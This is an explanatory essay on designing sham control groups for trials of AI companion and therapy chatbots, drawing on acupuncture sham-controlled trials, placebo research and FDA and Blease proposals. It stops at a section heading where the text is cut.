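# Sham controls for trials of AI companions and AI therapy apps

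## What a control group has to rule out

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional company. Its maker usually makes no medical claims for it. An AI therapy app is a conversational AI that a company or clinic offers to reduce symptoms such as depression or anxiety. Woebot, one of the earliest, led users through techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on habits of thought and behavior. Many people also talk about their troubles with general assistants such as ChatGPT. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, by Druart, Faria and colleagues, cites a British study in which 37% of adults had used chatbots for emotional or mental health support.

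Many chatbot users report feeling better. To test whether the chatbot is the reason, researchers run a randomized controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to the chatbot or a control group and compare the groups afterward. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, on average, so changes that would have happened anyway occur in both groups and cancel out. How much cancels out depends on what the control group gets. A sham control, a fake version of the product that looks and feels the same but lacks the ingredient being tested, can cancel out much more than a waiting list.

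### Measuring loneliness and mood

Four questionnaires recur in these trials. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel left out?", with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (always), so totals run from 20 to 80. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks, and totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way, with totals from 0 to 21. Lower scores are better on all three. On the WHO-5, a short well-being index from the World Health Organization, people rate five positive statements. Researchers usually rescale the total to 0–100, and higher scores are better. All four are self-reports, so the person supplying the score knows whether they have been talking to a chatbot.

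Because the scales differ in length, researchers convert results into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point gap between groups is a d of 0.5. Many papers give Hedges' g, which is d with a correction for small samples. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) follows the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Some papers instead divide one group's change over time by the standard deviation. The result looks like any other effect size, but it includes the effects of everything that happened to that group during that time.

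### Why scores improve anyway

Low mood often lifts without help, which researchers call natural recovery. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* cites figures from Whiteford and colleagues in which 23% of untreated cases of depression remitted within three months and 32% within six. The results of a three-month app trial will therefore include some of these recoveries even if the app has no effect.

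Regression to the mean is less intuitive. A score on a given day reflects a person's usual level plus that day's luck, good or bad. People tend to look for help when they feel worse than usual, and trials often admit only those who score above a cutoff, so the people who get in have had more than their share of bad luck. Next time the luck is ordinary and the average falls. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, followed 967 New Zealand students who answered the same drinking questionnaire twice, six months apart, with no treatment in between. The average for the whole group rose by 0.98 points. Among students who had scored 20 or more the first time, it fell by 1.99. Had researchers recruited only those heavy drinkers and given them an app, they would have recorded an improvement while drinking in the student body was going up. (Something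 else may have affected heavy and light drinkers differently, as McCambridge and colleagues acknowledge.)

Answering a questionnaire a second time can also lower the score. In *Bias in Self-Reports*, Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) recruited about 2,300 people online and randomly assigned half of them to complete the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts) twice, two weeks apart. The other half completed them only on the second date. On that date, people answering for the first time averaged 8.63 on the GAD-7 and 9.17 on the PHQ-8, while those answering again averaged 8.02 and 8.47. These differences are small, around d = 0.12. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* draws the opposite conclusion from seven studies of everyday mood, though Anvari and colleagues object that its comparisons within the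 same people could not separate the effect of repeated answering from the passage of time.

Much of this improvement seems to come quickly. In *Not just spontaneous remission*, Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) studied 8,744 patients of a Stockholm clinic that provides CBT over the internet. On average, the patients improved between screening and the start of treatment, but the length of the wait predicted the improvement only weakly, and only for depression symptoms. If slow recovery were the only cause, the patients who waited longest would have improved most.

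Attention may itself do people good. *Meditation training and non-native language training both reduce older adults loneliness* reports results from the Age-Well trial, in which meditation training cut loneliness by 0.40 points on the trial's measure and language training cut it by 0.42, while the group with no intervention showed no significant fall. Language training isn't designed to treat loneliness, so the most likely explanation is something the two courses had in common, perhaps a regular appointment or a reason to see people. A chatbot that asks about someone's day every evening may help in the same way, whatever its training or technique.

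A control group also has to rule out the effect of expectation. In *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013) mailed personalized feedback to 185 problem drinkers in Toronto. They told half that the feedback was the intervention and the other half that they were on a waiting list and would get the intervention in four weeks. Both groups received the same material. Four weeks later, 27.6% of those told they had received the intervention were drinking within safe limits, compared with 13.6% of those told they were waiting. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned to analyze this outcome and the three outcomes they had planned to analyze showed no overall difference.

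Finally, people like to please researchers. Someone who has had a month of free premium access from a university team may answer "sometimes" when "always" would be more accurate. Three such answers on the UCLA scale lower the total by 3 points, even though the person is no less lonely. Huhn and colleagues mention this kind of gratitude, and also that people may overstate their symptoms at screening to make sure of getting help. Both effects make the improvement over the trial look bigger than it is.

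### The types of control

The usual controls, in rough order of how much they rule out, are these.

| Control | What the group gets | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | There is no second group | Nothing |
| Waitlist | Nothing during the trial, and the product afterward | Natural recovery, regression to the mean, repeated measurement |
| Usual care | Whatever help people would otherwise use | The same, plus the benefit of ordinary help |
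| Active control | Another activity that takes similar time and attention, such as journaling or word games | Most of the effect of attention and routine, and some of expectation |
| Sham | A fake version without the ingredient under test | Expectation and the wish to please as well, if the fake convinces people |

Terms vary between papers. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions*, for instance, reserves "active control" for a proven treatment and calls a control for time and attention an "attention control".

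A waitlist can introduce its own error, because people who expect help next month may put off helping themselves. In the Toronto trial, among drinkers who had already begun to change, those who thought they were waiting had about six more drinks a week than those who thought they had been treated. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) reports results that fit this explanation. Across 333 trials, therapy had an effect of g = 0.95 against waitlists and 0.63 against usual care. The therapy groups improved about equally in both sets of trials, but people on waitlists improved less (0.37) than people in usual care (0.64). Part of that gap must come from the real treatment that usual care often includes, so it does not prove that waiting holds people back. Tong and colleagues argue against this idea because waitlist groups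 in their 107 trials of digital therapy improved over time. But a group can improve and still do worse than it would have if nobody had told it to wait.

Trials of mental health apps often use weak controls. In *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, a review of self-guided apps, 58% of the trials used only a waitlist or another passive control. The choice of control affects the size of the measured effect. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* lists effects on depression of d = 0.44 for Woebot against a self-help e-book, 0.98 for another chatbot against a waitlist, and 1.53 for a third with no control group. The products and users also differed, so the controls cannot explain all of the variation, but one would expect larger effects with weaker controls. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven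 conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, pooled trials in university students and found an effect on depression of g = 0.41 against waitlists. The two trials that used another chatbot as the control were too small to determine whether any advantage remained.

A sham control must have no effect on the outcome beyond the placebo effect, so another chatbot does not automatically qualify. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. ChatGPT is a demanding active control because it can offer sympathy and sensible advice of its own. To build a sham, researchers must first decide which ingredient they are testing, because they have to remove it.

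### Placebo response and placebo effect

People use "placebo" for two quantities. The placebo response is all the change in a sham group, whatever its cause. The placebo effect is only the part that comes from expectation, conditioning (the learned link between, say, taking a pill and feeling relief) or the setting of care. Benedetti (2025), in *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, points out that a trial with only a treatment group and a placebo group cannot separate them. To isolate the placebo effect, researchers need to subtract the change in an untreated group from the change in the placebo group, but few clinical trials include an untreated group.

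Tong and colleagues report that sham groups in digital therapy trials improved by g = 0.46 within eight weeks, which is a placebo response. Waitlist groups improved by 0.23 over the same period. The difference of 0.23 can't be treated as the placebo effect, because the two figures come mostly from different trials with different participants. Groups that received information, such as a pamphlet or a website, on top of their usual care improved by 0.53, more than the sham groups did. A pamphlet is unlikely to raise more hope than a convincing fake therapy, so the usual care or the mix of patients probably accounts for the difference.

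*Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety* (Kirsch, 2019) describes a well-known attempt at the same subtraction for antidepressants. People on placebo improved 75% as much as people on the drug, and people with no treatment improved 25% as much. That leaves 50% of the drug group's improvement for the placebo effect and 25% for the drug. But the untreated groups came from psychotherapy studies, so this calculation also mixes different sets of patients. A trial that randomizes people to all three groups avoids this problem.

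### One product, two benefits

In an invented example, researchers randomly assign lonely adults to a companion chatbot, a sham version of it or a waitlist. Each group starts with an average score of 50 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale and a standard deviation of 10. A month later the companion group averages 44, the sham group 46 and the waitlist group 49.

| Comparison | Difference in points | d | What it estimates |
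|---|---|---|---|
| Companion group, before and after | 6 | 0.6 | All the change, whatever its cause |
| Companion against waitlist | 5 | 0.5 | Having the product instead of waiting for it |
| Companion against sham | 2 | 0.2 | The ingredient that the sham lacks |
| Sham against waitlist | 3 | 0.3 | The placebo effect, if the sham is inert |

From the same trial, the company could correctly advertise a benefit of 5 points over the waitlist, and a critic could correctly put the benefit at 2 points over the sham. The 5-point figure is relevant to a lonely person deciding whether to sign up now or do nothing for a month. The 2-point figure is the specific effect, the part of the benefit that the tested ingredient causes, and it matters to anyone who wants to know whether that ingredient is worth including. The 3-point difference between sham and waitlist is the least certain. It includes any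 polite answers from people who believed they had the real product, and it would be too large if the waitlist had discouraged people from making friends in the meantime.

This subtraction assumes that the parts add up: 1 point that would have come anyway, 3 from the placebo effect and 2 from the ingredient make 6. That requires the ingredient to add the same 2 points whether or not the user expects to feel better. But the companion may help only people who confide in it, and perhaps only those who believe in it confide. Then the ingredient would add nothing for a user with no expectations. Or the ingredient might add 4 points on its own, but expectation has already produced some of the same relief, so the trial can detect only the remaining 2. Cunningham and colleagues raise the first possibility about their own trial, since people who think they have received an intervention may read it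 more carefully. McCambridge and colleagues raise the second about questionnaires that prompt people to cut down before the treatment can. A three-group trial gives the same 6, 4 and 1 in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them, and the case against relying on shams depends partly on how often the parts fail to add up.

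## How acupuncture trials built their shams and what they found

Acupuncture researchers have run many three-group trials, giving some patients real acupuncture, some a sham and some neither. An acupuncturist pushes thin needles through the skin at particular points on the body. In the traditional theory, these points lie on channels called meridians, which carry an energy called qi. Many practitioners no longer rely on this theory, but Vickers, Vertosick and colleagues acknowledge in *Acupuncture for Chronic Pain* (2017) that nobody has explained how a few needles could reduce pain for months afterward.

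An acupuncture session involves more than needling. The patient describes the pain to someone who takes an interest. The acupuncturist chooses the points, touches the skin, inserts the needles and often twirls them until the patient feels a dull ache called de qi. The patient then lies quietly for 20 or 30 minutes. A sham has to omit part of this and keep the rest, and researchers have chosen different parts to omit.

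### What each sham removes

Researchers test whether the traditional points matter by putting real needles away from those points. The patient still gets the consultation, the prick and the tiny wound. They test depth and stimulation with shallow needling, also called minimal acupuncture, in which the needle goes just under the skin and the acupuncturist doesn't try to produce de qi. Many trials change both location and depth at once, so if real acupuncture did better, the result would not show which had made the difference.

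Both of these shams break the skin. *Placebo Acupuncture Devices* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2013) describes a blunt needle that doesn't, introduced by Streitberger and Kleinhenz in 1998. The tip presses on the skin, the patient feels a slight prick, and the shaft slides up into the handle so that the needle seems to go in. Sixty healthy volunteers who tried both this needle and a real one could not tell them apart. The Park needle is also blunt, but a pair of sliding tubes holds it firmly enough for the acupuncturist to lift, push and rotate it like a real one. The tubes restrict its angle, which makes it awkward to use at points that need a slanting insertion.

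An acupuncturist using a Streitberger or Park needle knows it is fake and may reveal this to the patient. Takakura and Yajima built a Japanese version to prevent this. Its tube contains stuffing that the blunt needle sinks into, so the acupuncturist feels something like the resistance of flesh. In tests, experienced acupuncturists did no better than chance at telling which needle they had used.

Cheaper shams work if the patient can't see them. An acupuncturist treating the back can tap a toothpick against the skin through the plastic guide tube that normally holds a needle. Zhu and colleagues warn that teams make these devices slightly differently, which makes the trials hard to repeat exactly.

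A switched-off laser is a sham that doesn't even touch the skin. Some acupuncturists use a weak infrared laser instead of needles, and since infrared is invisible, the manufacturer adds a red light and a beep to show that the device is on. The sham version keeps the light and the beep but emits no laser. In *Is Sham Laser a Valid Control for Acupuncture Trials?*, Irnich, Salih and colleagues (2011) held real and fake lasers 5 millimeters above the skin of 34 volunteers. Neither the volunteers nor the person holding the device could reliably tell which was which. The researchers also pooled data on 186 patients from three earlier trials and found that patients rated the fake laser about as credible as needles. Still, the sham laser is a different experience from needling, because it adds a machine with a red light as well as removing the needles placed by hand.

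| Sham | What it removes | What real acupuncture would show by doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Real needles at the wrong points | The traditional location | The choice of point matters |
| Shallow needling at the right points | Depth and de qi | Deep insertion or stimulation matters |
| Retracting needle or toothpick at the right points | The puncture | Breaking the skin matters |
| Switched-off laser at the right points | The puncture and the touch | Some physical contact matters |

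The meaning of "no better than sham" therefore depends on the sham. If acupuncture does no better than needles at the wrong points, that counts against the theory of meridians but not against the view that any needle dulls pain. If it does no better than a toothpick, that counts against both.

### Two large trials for back pain

Haake, Muller and colleagues (2007), in *German acupuncture trials (GERAC) for chronic low back pain*, randomly assigned 1,162 patients, who had had back pain for eight years on average, to real acupuncture, a sham or conventional therapy. The sham was shallow needling away from the traditional points, and both needle groups had ten half-hour sessions. Conventional therapy followed German guidelines and combined drugs, physiotherapy and exercise. Six months later, 47.6% of the acupuncture group, 44.2% of the sham group and 27.4% of the conventional group had responded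 to treatment, meaning that their pain or their everyday functioning had improved by a set amount.

Both kinds of needling did much better than ordinary treatment. But after eight years most of these patients had presumably already tried drugs and exercise, and those who were given more of the same knew it, so disappointment may explain some of the gap. The near-tie between real and sham needles also doesn't rule out a difference between them. With 387 people in each needle group, the data are compatible with anything from about a 4-point advantage for the sham to about a 10-point advantage for real acupuncture.

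Musial (2019), in *Acupuncture for the Treatment of Pain*, describes a parallel set of German trials with a similar pattern. For migraine, tension headache and back pain, real and minimal acupuncture both beat a waitlist, but for osteoarthritis of the knee, only real acupuncture brought significant relief.

*A randomized trial comparing acupuncture, simulated acupuncture, and usual care* (Cherkin, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) reports an American trial whose sham did not puncture the skin. The researchers assigned 638 adults with chronic back pain to one of four groups. The first group got needles at points a diagnostician chose for each patient. The second got needles at a standard set of points, and the third got a toothpick in a guide tube at those same points. The fourth continued with usual care only. The first three groups had ten sessions over seven weeks.

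The researchers measured disability on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 23. At eight weeks, the average score had improved by 4.4 points with individualized needling, 4.5 with standardized needling, 4.4 with toothpicks and 2.1 with usual care. Sixty percent of those who got needles or toothpicks had a clinically meaningful improvement, compared with 39% in usual care. A year after the trial began, the needle and toothpick groups were still doing better than usual care on disability, but no longer on how much their symptoms bothered them.

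Cherkin and colleagues compared four groups and found that neither tailoring the points to the patient nor breaking the skin made a difference. Patients who received real or simulated acupuncture improved by about 2.3 points more than those who received usual care. None of the patients had tried acupuncture before, which made the toothpick easier to pass off as a needle. *Characteristics of patients with chronic back pain who benefit from acupuncture*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports that the researchers told participants they were comparing "different methods of stimulating acupuncture points". Because participants weren't told to expect a sham, the toothpick may have raised more hope than it would have in a trial that announced a placebo.

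In a statement from Group Health Center for Health Studies, *Acupuncture eases chronic low back pain in SPINE trial* (2009), Sherman offered two explanations for the toothpick's success. The tapping itself may have had a physiological effect, since some historical styles of acupuncture use needles that don't penetrate the skin. Or the treatment setting may matter more than anything done to the skin. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations, because the toothpick group got both the tapping and the setting.

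### Pooling the trials

If the needles have only a small effect beyond the sham, most single trials will miss it. Vickers and his co-authors therefore asked research teams for their raw data, reanalyzed each trial in the same way and combined the results. The first analysis (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2012) covered 17,922 patients from 29 trials, and the 2017 update covers 20,827 patients from 39 trials published by the end of 2015. The researchers included only trials in which nobody could have known or influenced which group the next patient would join.

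| Condition | Effect against sham | Effect against no acupuncture |
|---|---|---|
| Back and neck pain | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Osteoarthritis | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Chronic headache | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Shoulder pain | 0.57 | Too few trials |

These are differences in standard deviations, like d. "No acupuncture" ranges from waitlists to physiotherapy that both groups received. Vickers and colleagues translate the typical result into a pain scale from 0 to 100. In their example, patients start at 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and by the end of the trial might average 43 without acupuncture, 35 with a sham and 30 with real acupuncture. The acupuncture group therefore improves by 30 points, of which 17 would have come anyway, 8 come with the sham and 5 more with real acupuncture. If a response means halving one's pain, about 30% respond without acupuncture, 42.5% with a sham and 50% with real acupuncture.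 That 7.5-point advantage over sham is within the range consistent with the GERAC results, although the two use different definitions of response.

Three Spanish trials led by Jorge Vas raise the averages. The effect in the neck pain trial was about five times the pooled estimate. Without these three trials, acupuncture's advantage over sham falls from 0.30 to 0.19 for back and neck pain and from 0.24 to 0.18 for osteoarthritis. Smaller trials also tended to show larger effects against sham, as one would expect if small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. Vickers and colleagues calculate that it would take 51 unpublished trials of 100 patients each, all moderately favoring sham, to make the overall difference statistically insignificant.

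A harder problem is that the acupuncturists nearly always knew which treatment they were giving. Excluding the trials in which patients might have recognized the sham barely changed the results, but the acupuncturist's knowledge could still have affected patients who couldn't tell which needle they had. An acupuncturist who has spent ten sessions pretending to treat a patient may be a little less encouraging than one who believes in the treatment. That difference could account for much of an advantage as small as 0.2.

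Paley and Johnson (2019), in *Acupuncture for the Relief of Chronic Pain*, reviewed 177 systematic reviews and called the evidence "conflicting and inconclusive", largely because so many of the underlying trials were small or badly designed. Vickers and colleagues excluded many of the worst trials, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

### How the control changes the result

The same collaboration examined whether the kind of control affected the size of the benefit. In *Influence of Control Group on Effect Size in Trials of Acupuncture*, MacPherson, Vertosick and colleagues (2014) sorted 20 trials by their sham. Acupuncture's effect size was 0.17 against shams that broke the skin, 0.38 against shams without needles, and 0.76 against retracting needles (0.43 without the Vas trials). They concluded that penetrating needles "appear to have important physiologic activity" and advised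 researchers not to use them as shams.

The advice may be sound, but later data weakened the evidence for it. In the 2017 update, acupuncture's advantage over penetrating shams was 0.30 smaller than its advantage over other shams, which was barely statistically significant. Without the Vas trials, the difference shrank to 0.07 and chance could easily explain it. MacPherson and colleagues' comparison also confounds skin penetration with needle location, because every trial with a penetrating sham put the needles at the wrong points, and nearly all the trials with retracting needles put them at the right ones. Most of the penetrating shams also came from the big German trials, which may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the needles.

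What the other control groups received seems to matter more. In the 2017 update, acupuncture had an effect of 0.34 when the control group received a planned course of treatment such as physiotherapy, and 0.50 when it received usual care. In two trials that restricted which other treatments the control group could use, the effect was 1.14. Vickers and colleagues found no comparable differences between styles of acupuncture, such as traditional or Western, or between fixed and individually chosen points.

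### Whether touching the skin is a treatment

Lund, Näslund and Lundeberg (2009), in *Minimal acupuncture is not a valid placebo control in randomised controlled trials*, argue that shallow and blunt needles have effects beyond placebo, because touching the skin activates nerves that carry signals to the brain. These signals produce what they call a "limbic touch response", a change in the brain areas involved in emotion.

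Musial cites further evidence. Some nerve fibers in human skin respond to gentle stroking and seem to produce feelings of calm. In one brain-imaging experiment, holding someone's hand, even a stranger's, dampened the brain's response to a threat. Blunt needles can also produce de qi that patients can't distinguish from the de qi of real acupuncture. In migraine trials, people who got sham acupuncture improved more than those who got placebo pills.

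None of this establishes that a blunt needle relieves pain by physical means. A course of sham acupuncture involves hours of attention and an elaborate ritual, so it could outperform a pill even if the touch did nothing. Feeling de qi from a blunt needle isn't much evidence that the needle is physically active either, because people can feel de qi when nothing has touched them. In Irnich and colleagues' laser experiment, volunteers reported sensations like de qi in 46% of applications of the working laser and 49% of applications of the fake one, which only shone a faint red light at them.

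In the most direct test, *Is Skin-Touch Sham Needle Not Placebo?* (Takayama, Yajima and colleagues, 2015) compared a blunt needle that presses on the skin with one whose tip stops short of it. The team included Takakura and Yajima, who invented the Japanese needle. They gave 23 healthy volunteers mildly painful electric shocks on the forearm and asked them to rate the pain before, during and after 20 minutes with a needle on the hand. Each volunteer was tested with the touching needle, the non-touching needle and no needle, on different days in random order. Neither the volunteers nor the acupuncturist knew which needle was in use, and the acupuncturist guessed wrong more often than right. Pain ratings did not differ significantly among the three conditions at any point.

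In an earlier experiment by the same team, the touching needle had relieved pain compared with no treatment, and a penetrating needle had done no better. Takayama and colleagues think expectation explains why the touching needle worked then but not in the later experiment. The earlier volunteers knew they might get real acupuncture, whereas the later ones knew both needles were fakes. If touch relieved pain on its own, it should have worked both times. They also answer the objection that touch activates nerves, arguing that any placebo people notice does something to the nervous system, so what matters is whether it has a specific effect on pain.

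The experiment's twenty-three volunteers were too few to rule out a small effect. They were also healthy and recruited from an acupuncture school. Results from twenty minutes with one needle may have little bearing on ten sessions for a chronic backache. The base of the non-touching needle also rested on the skin, so both needles involved some contact. The experiment had no real acupuncture group, and none of its three conditions differed. We therefore can't be sure it had assay sensitivity, meaning that it could have detected pain relief from any needle. The result counts against a large, immediate effect of touch, but a modest effect that builds up over weeks remains possible.

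### Three readings of the same numbers

Colquhoun and Novella (2013), in *Acupuncture Is Theatrical Placebo*, conclude from the near-ties between real and sham acupuncture that acupuncture is a placebo. They point to the large German and American trials, in which it made little difference where the needles went or whether they went in at all. On his website, Colquhoun adds that research has found no effect big enough for patients to notice and that, after more than 3,000 trials, no more are needed. Novella, in *Acupuncture Doesn't Work*, calls any specific effect that remains "so tiny as to be clinically insignificant". This reading easily explains the toothpick result. The advantage of about 0.2 in the pooled trials is harder to explain, and those who hold this view have to attribute it to bias or dismiss it as too small to matter.

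Vickers and colleagues believe that the 0.2 difference between acupuncture and sham is real. They note that doctors routinely prescribe anti-inflammatory painkillers, which beat placebo by only 0.23 in osteoarthritis of the knee and by less than 0.20 in chronic back pain. Drug trials can keep the doctor from knowing who gets the placebo, though, which makes a small effect easier to trust. Vickers and colleagues argue that the larger gap of about 0.5 between acupuncture and no acupuncture is the relevant one, rather than the gap with sham, because that is the choice a patient in a doctor's office is making.

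That argument would also support any other harmless ritual that patients liked. Vickers and colleagues respond that other treatments cannot easily reproduce the nonspecific benefits of acupuncture. Cherkin's toothpick sham did reproduce all of the benefit at eight weeks, but only by copying the rest of the acupuncture session. Vickers and Colquhoun disagree in large part about which comparison decides whether a treatment works, and no further trial could settle that. The choice of comparison can affect treatment guidelines. Paley and Johnson note that NICE, which writes England's guidelines, dropped acupuncture for low back pain in 2016 because it did no better than sham, although the trial evidence had barely changed since NICE recommended it in 2009.

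Lund, Näslund and Lundeberg favor the interpretation that sham acupuncture is a weaker dose of the treatment. On this view, real and sham acupuncture produce similar results because both stimulate the nerves, so subtracting the sham result removes part of the real effect. If they are right, the advantage over sham should grow as shams become less like acupuncture. MacPherson and colleagues found roughly that pattern, but it was weaker in the update. Takayama and colleagues argue that if pressing with a blunt tip works as well as a needle, there is no reason to accept the small risks of puncturing people.

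The idea that a sham is a weaker dose of acupuncture can also become impossible to test if acupuncture is defined too broadly. Wang, Harris and colleagues (2013), who defended acupuncture, define it to include pressure, heat, lasers, suction and ultrasound as well as needles. Under that definition, the toothpick was a form of acupuncture, and so is almost any sham that touches the patient. To keep the idea testable, its supporters would need to say in advance which sham they would accept as inert.

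*A Systematic Review of the Effect of Expectancy on Treatment Responses* lists another possibility, that needling is only one of several active parts of a visit. If the diagnosis, the advice and the relationship with the practitioner also help, a sham that keeps them will do well even if deceiving patients has no effect.

The clearest evidence from the trials is against the traditional theory, because moving the needles to the wrong points, or choosing points for each patient individually, changes the result little or not at all. The trials also show that patients with chronic pain report feeling better after a course of acupuncture than without one. The remaining 0.2 could be a small effect of the needles, a byproduct of practitioners knowing which treatment they gave, or what is left after subtracting a partly active sham. The existing trials aren't enough to determine which.

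### What carries over to chatbots

Researchers planning a sham chatbot must also choose what to remove. An AI therapy app might offer CBT exercises, a sympathetic tone, a memory of earlier conversations and replies that fit what the user has just written. A sham that chats sympathetically but leaves out the exercises resembles needles at the wrong points. If the app does no better than this sham, the exercises add little, but talking to the app may still help. A sham that sends stock replies whatever the user writes is closer to the switched-off laser, because it removes nearly everything except the ritual of using the app. Readers would learn little from a finding of "no better than a sham chatbot" unless they knew which kind of sham the researchers had built.

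A sham that acts as a weaker dose of the treatment is likely to be a bigger problem for chatbots than for acupuncture. A sham companion that asks about someone's day and responds kindly is plainly a mild form of companionship, whereas it takes a physiological argument to show that a toothpick is a mild form of acupuncture. If lonely users did equally well with the companion and the sham, the trial could not settle a dispute between a company that said both had worked and a critic who said neither had.

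Adding a usual-care group to a trial that compares a treatment with a sham can show whether either one helps. Had Cherkin and colleagues tested only needles and toothpicks, they would have seen both groups improve by the same amount and could not have told whether either treatment had helped. Had they tested only needles and usual care, they would probably have credited the needles. Chatbot researchers can also test their sham, as Takayama and colleagues did, by comparing it with an even barer version and with no treatment. Doing this before the main trial would show whether the sham is a treatment in its own right.

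Sham-controlled trials need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, about acupuncture's advantage over no acupuncture, researchers need roughly 65 people in each group. To detect an effect of 0.2, about its advantage over sham, they need nearly 400 in each group. A chatbot trial with 50 people per group could easily find a benefit over a waitlist but no significant benefit over a sham, even if the ingredient under test worked as intended.

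Chatbot trials differ from acupuncture trials in several ways, some of which make blinding and replication easier. A chatbot trial has no human practitioner who might reveal which treatment a participant is getting. Software can deliver the real and sham versions with the same screens and reminders, and the research staff need not know who has which. Researchers can also save the exact program and a transcript of every conversation, whereas another laboratory can only approximate a homemade toothpick device. Saving the program works only if the company doesn't update the model during the trial.

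But the lack of a practitioner also makes it harder to separate a chatbot's technique from its attention. In acupuncture, researchers can blunt the needle without changing the attention the practitioner gives. In a chatbot, the conversation supplies both, so making the replies less skillful also makes the chatbot seem less attentive. A user who gets duller replies may then write less and stop coming back, while a patient treated with a blunt needle still receives the full half hour.

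Chatbots also have more prior plausibility than acupuncture. Critics of acupuncture already believe that meridians don't exist, so they readily take a tie with sham to mean that the treatment has no effect of its own. Few people doubt that a conversation can change someone's mood, so if a chatbot tied with its sham, the more likely explanation would be that its designers had misjudged which part of the conversation helps.

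Finally, most acupuncture shams depend on hiding something from the patient, who can't see the tip of the needle or is lying face down. But chatbot users read every word of the treatment, and many have already used ChatGPT and know what a good reply looks like.

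## The case for requiring a sham chatbot

Supporters of sham controls point to the placebo response, which Tong and colleagues estimate at almost half a standard deviation in digital therapy trials. A company could therefore give depressed people an app with no active ingredient and still report that their symptoms improved. Comparing the app with a waitlist would account for some of this improvement, but not the part due to expectation.

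Druart and colleagues suggest that chatbots, because they seem to empathize and adapt to each user, may raise expectations more than older apps with fixed scripts did. The researchers have not measured this. If they are right, expectation will add more to a chatbot's advantage over a waitlist than it did to an older app's.

*Out of Control* (Blease, 2023) uses the term "digital placebo effects" for relief that comes from a product's design and presentation, such as attractive screens or a convincing explanation of why it should work. A company can improve these without improving the therapy. If it tests its chatbot only against a waitlist, it can credit the AI with relief that a much simpler program would also have provided. An insurer deciding whether to pay for the chatbot needs to know whether a free alternative would work as well. A benefit that depends on excitement about AI may also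 shrink as the excitement fades.

Blease cites a review by Lutz and colleagues of 14 randomized trials of digital therapies. Half compared the product with a waitlist or usual care. The other half used some kind of sham, but most did not describe it clearly, and none of the 14 reported checking whether participants had guessed their group.

### The FDA's specification

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software intended to treat illness, describes a suitable sham in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for a November 2025 meeting of its outside advisers. The FDA explains that trials typically use a sham or active control that matches the device in "all aspects, except for the specific therapeutic element", because placebo responses are high in behavioral health. The matching should keep participants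 from working out which version they have and from dropping out of the control group.

The FDA lists several features that a sham should share with the real version. People should use both versions equally often and for about the same length of time. The two should be similarly easy to use and lead people through similar steps. The sham's content should resemble the real content with the intervention taken out, and it should copy whatever has no therapeutic purpose, such as images, sounds and game features. The list also includes privacy protection, which a sham chatbot would need because people would confide in it as they would in the real one.

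Time on task would be hard to match between a chatbot and its sham, because people may stop using a sham that gives dull replies. Researchers could prescribe a fixed number of sessions, but then they would no longer be testing a product that people open whenever they feel like talking.

The FDA also wants researchers to protect the blinding by training all staff the same way, giving both groups comparable instructions, and having the blinding procedures independently evaluated before the main trial begins. A company can't repair a trial if it discovers afterward that most participants recognized the sham.

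None of this is binding, and the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency asked the advisers for their views on sham devices for generative AI. It had little experience to draw on, since none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorized by then was for mental health.

### Blease's principles

The FDA's formula depends on knowing what the "therapeutic element" is. Blease's first principle is that researchers must name this element before they design the trial, though they don't have to explain how it works. This is easy in a drug trial because the element is the drug. If the real pill is red, round and sour, the placebo should be too, but without the drug. It is harder with a chatbot because several parts of it could plausibly be the therapeutic element.

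Blease's second principle, "structural isomorphism", is that the sham should have the same structure as the product apart from the named element. The two should match as closely as possible in the quality of the interface, the number and length of sessions, the training, and the explanation of why the program should help. If researchers think several elements help, she recommends a dismantling study, which compares the full product with a version that lacks one of them.

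Her third principle is about blinding. The sham needs its own plausible rationale, which researchers should test on people before the trial. During the trial, staff should not know who has which version, and researchers might ask participants to guess which one they have.

Blease illustrates these principles with EaseVRx, a virtual reality program for lower back pain. Patients in both groups were supposed to do one session a day for 56 days, and the sessions were about equally long. But the EaseVRx group got immersive 3D scenes with CBT lessons, guided breathing and an explanation of how the program worked, while the sham group watched flat nature films with neutral music and got no explanation. EaseVRx reduced pain more than the sham did, but the trial can't show whether the CBT, the virtual reality or the better presentation caused the difference, because the sham lacked all three.

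Blease goes too far in claiming that waitlists have "no capacity to screen out placebo responses". She counts natural recovery as part of the placebo response, and people on a waitlist also recover naturally, so a waitlist control screens out that part. To argue against waitlists, she only needs to claim that they don't screen out the effects of expectation.

### Eleven types of control

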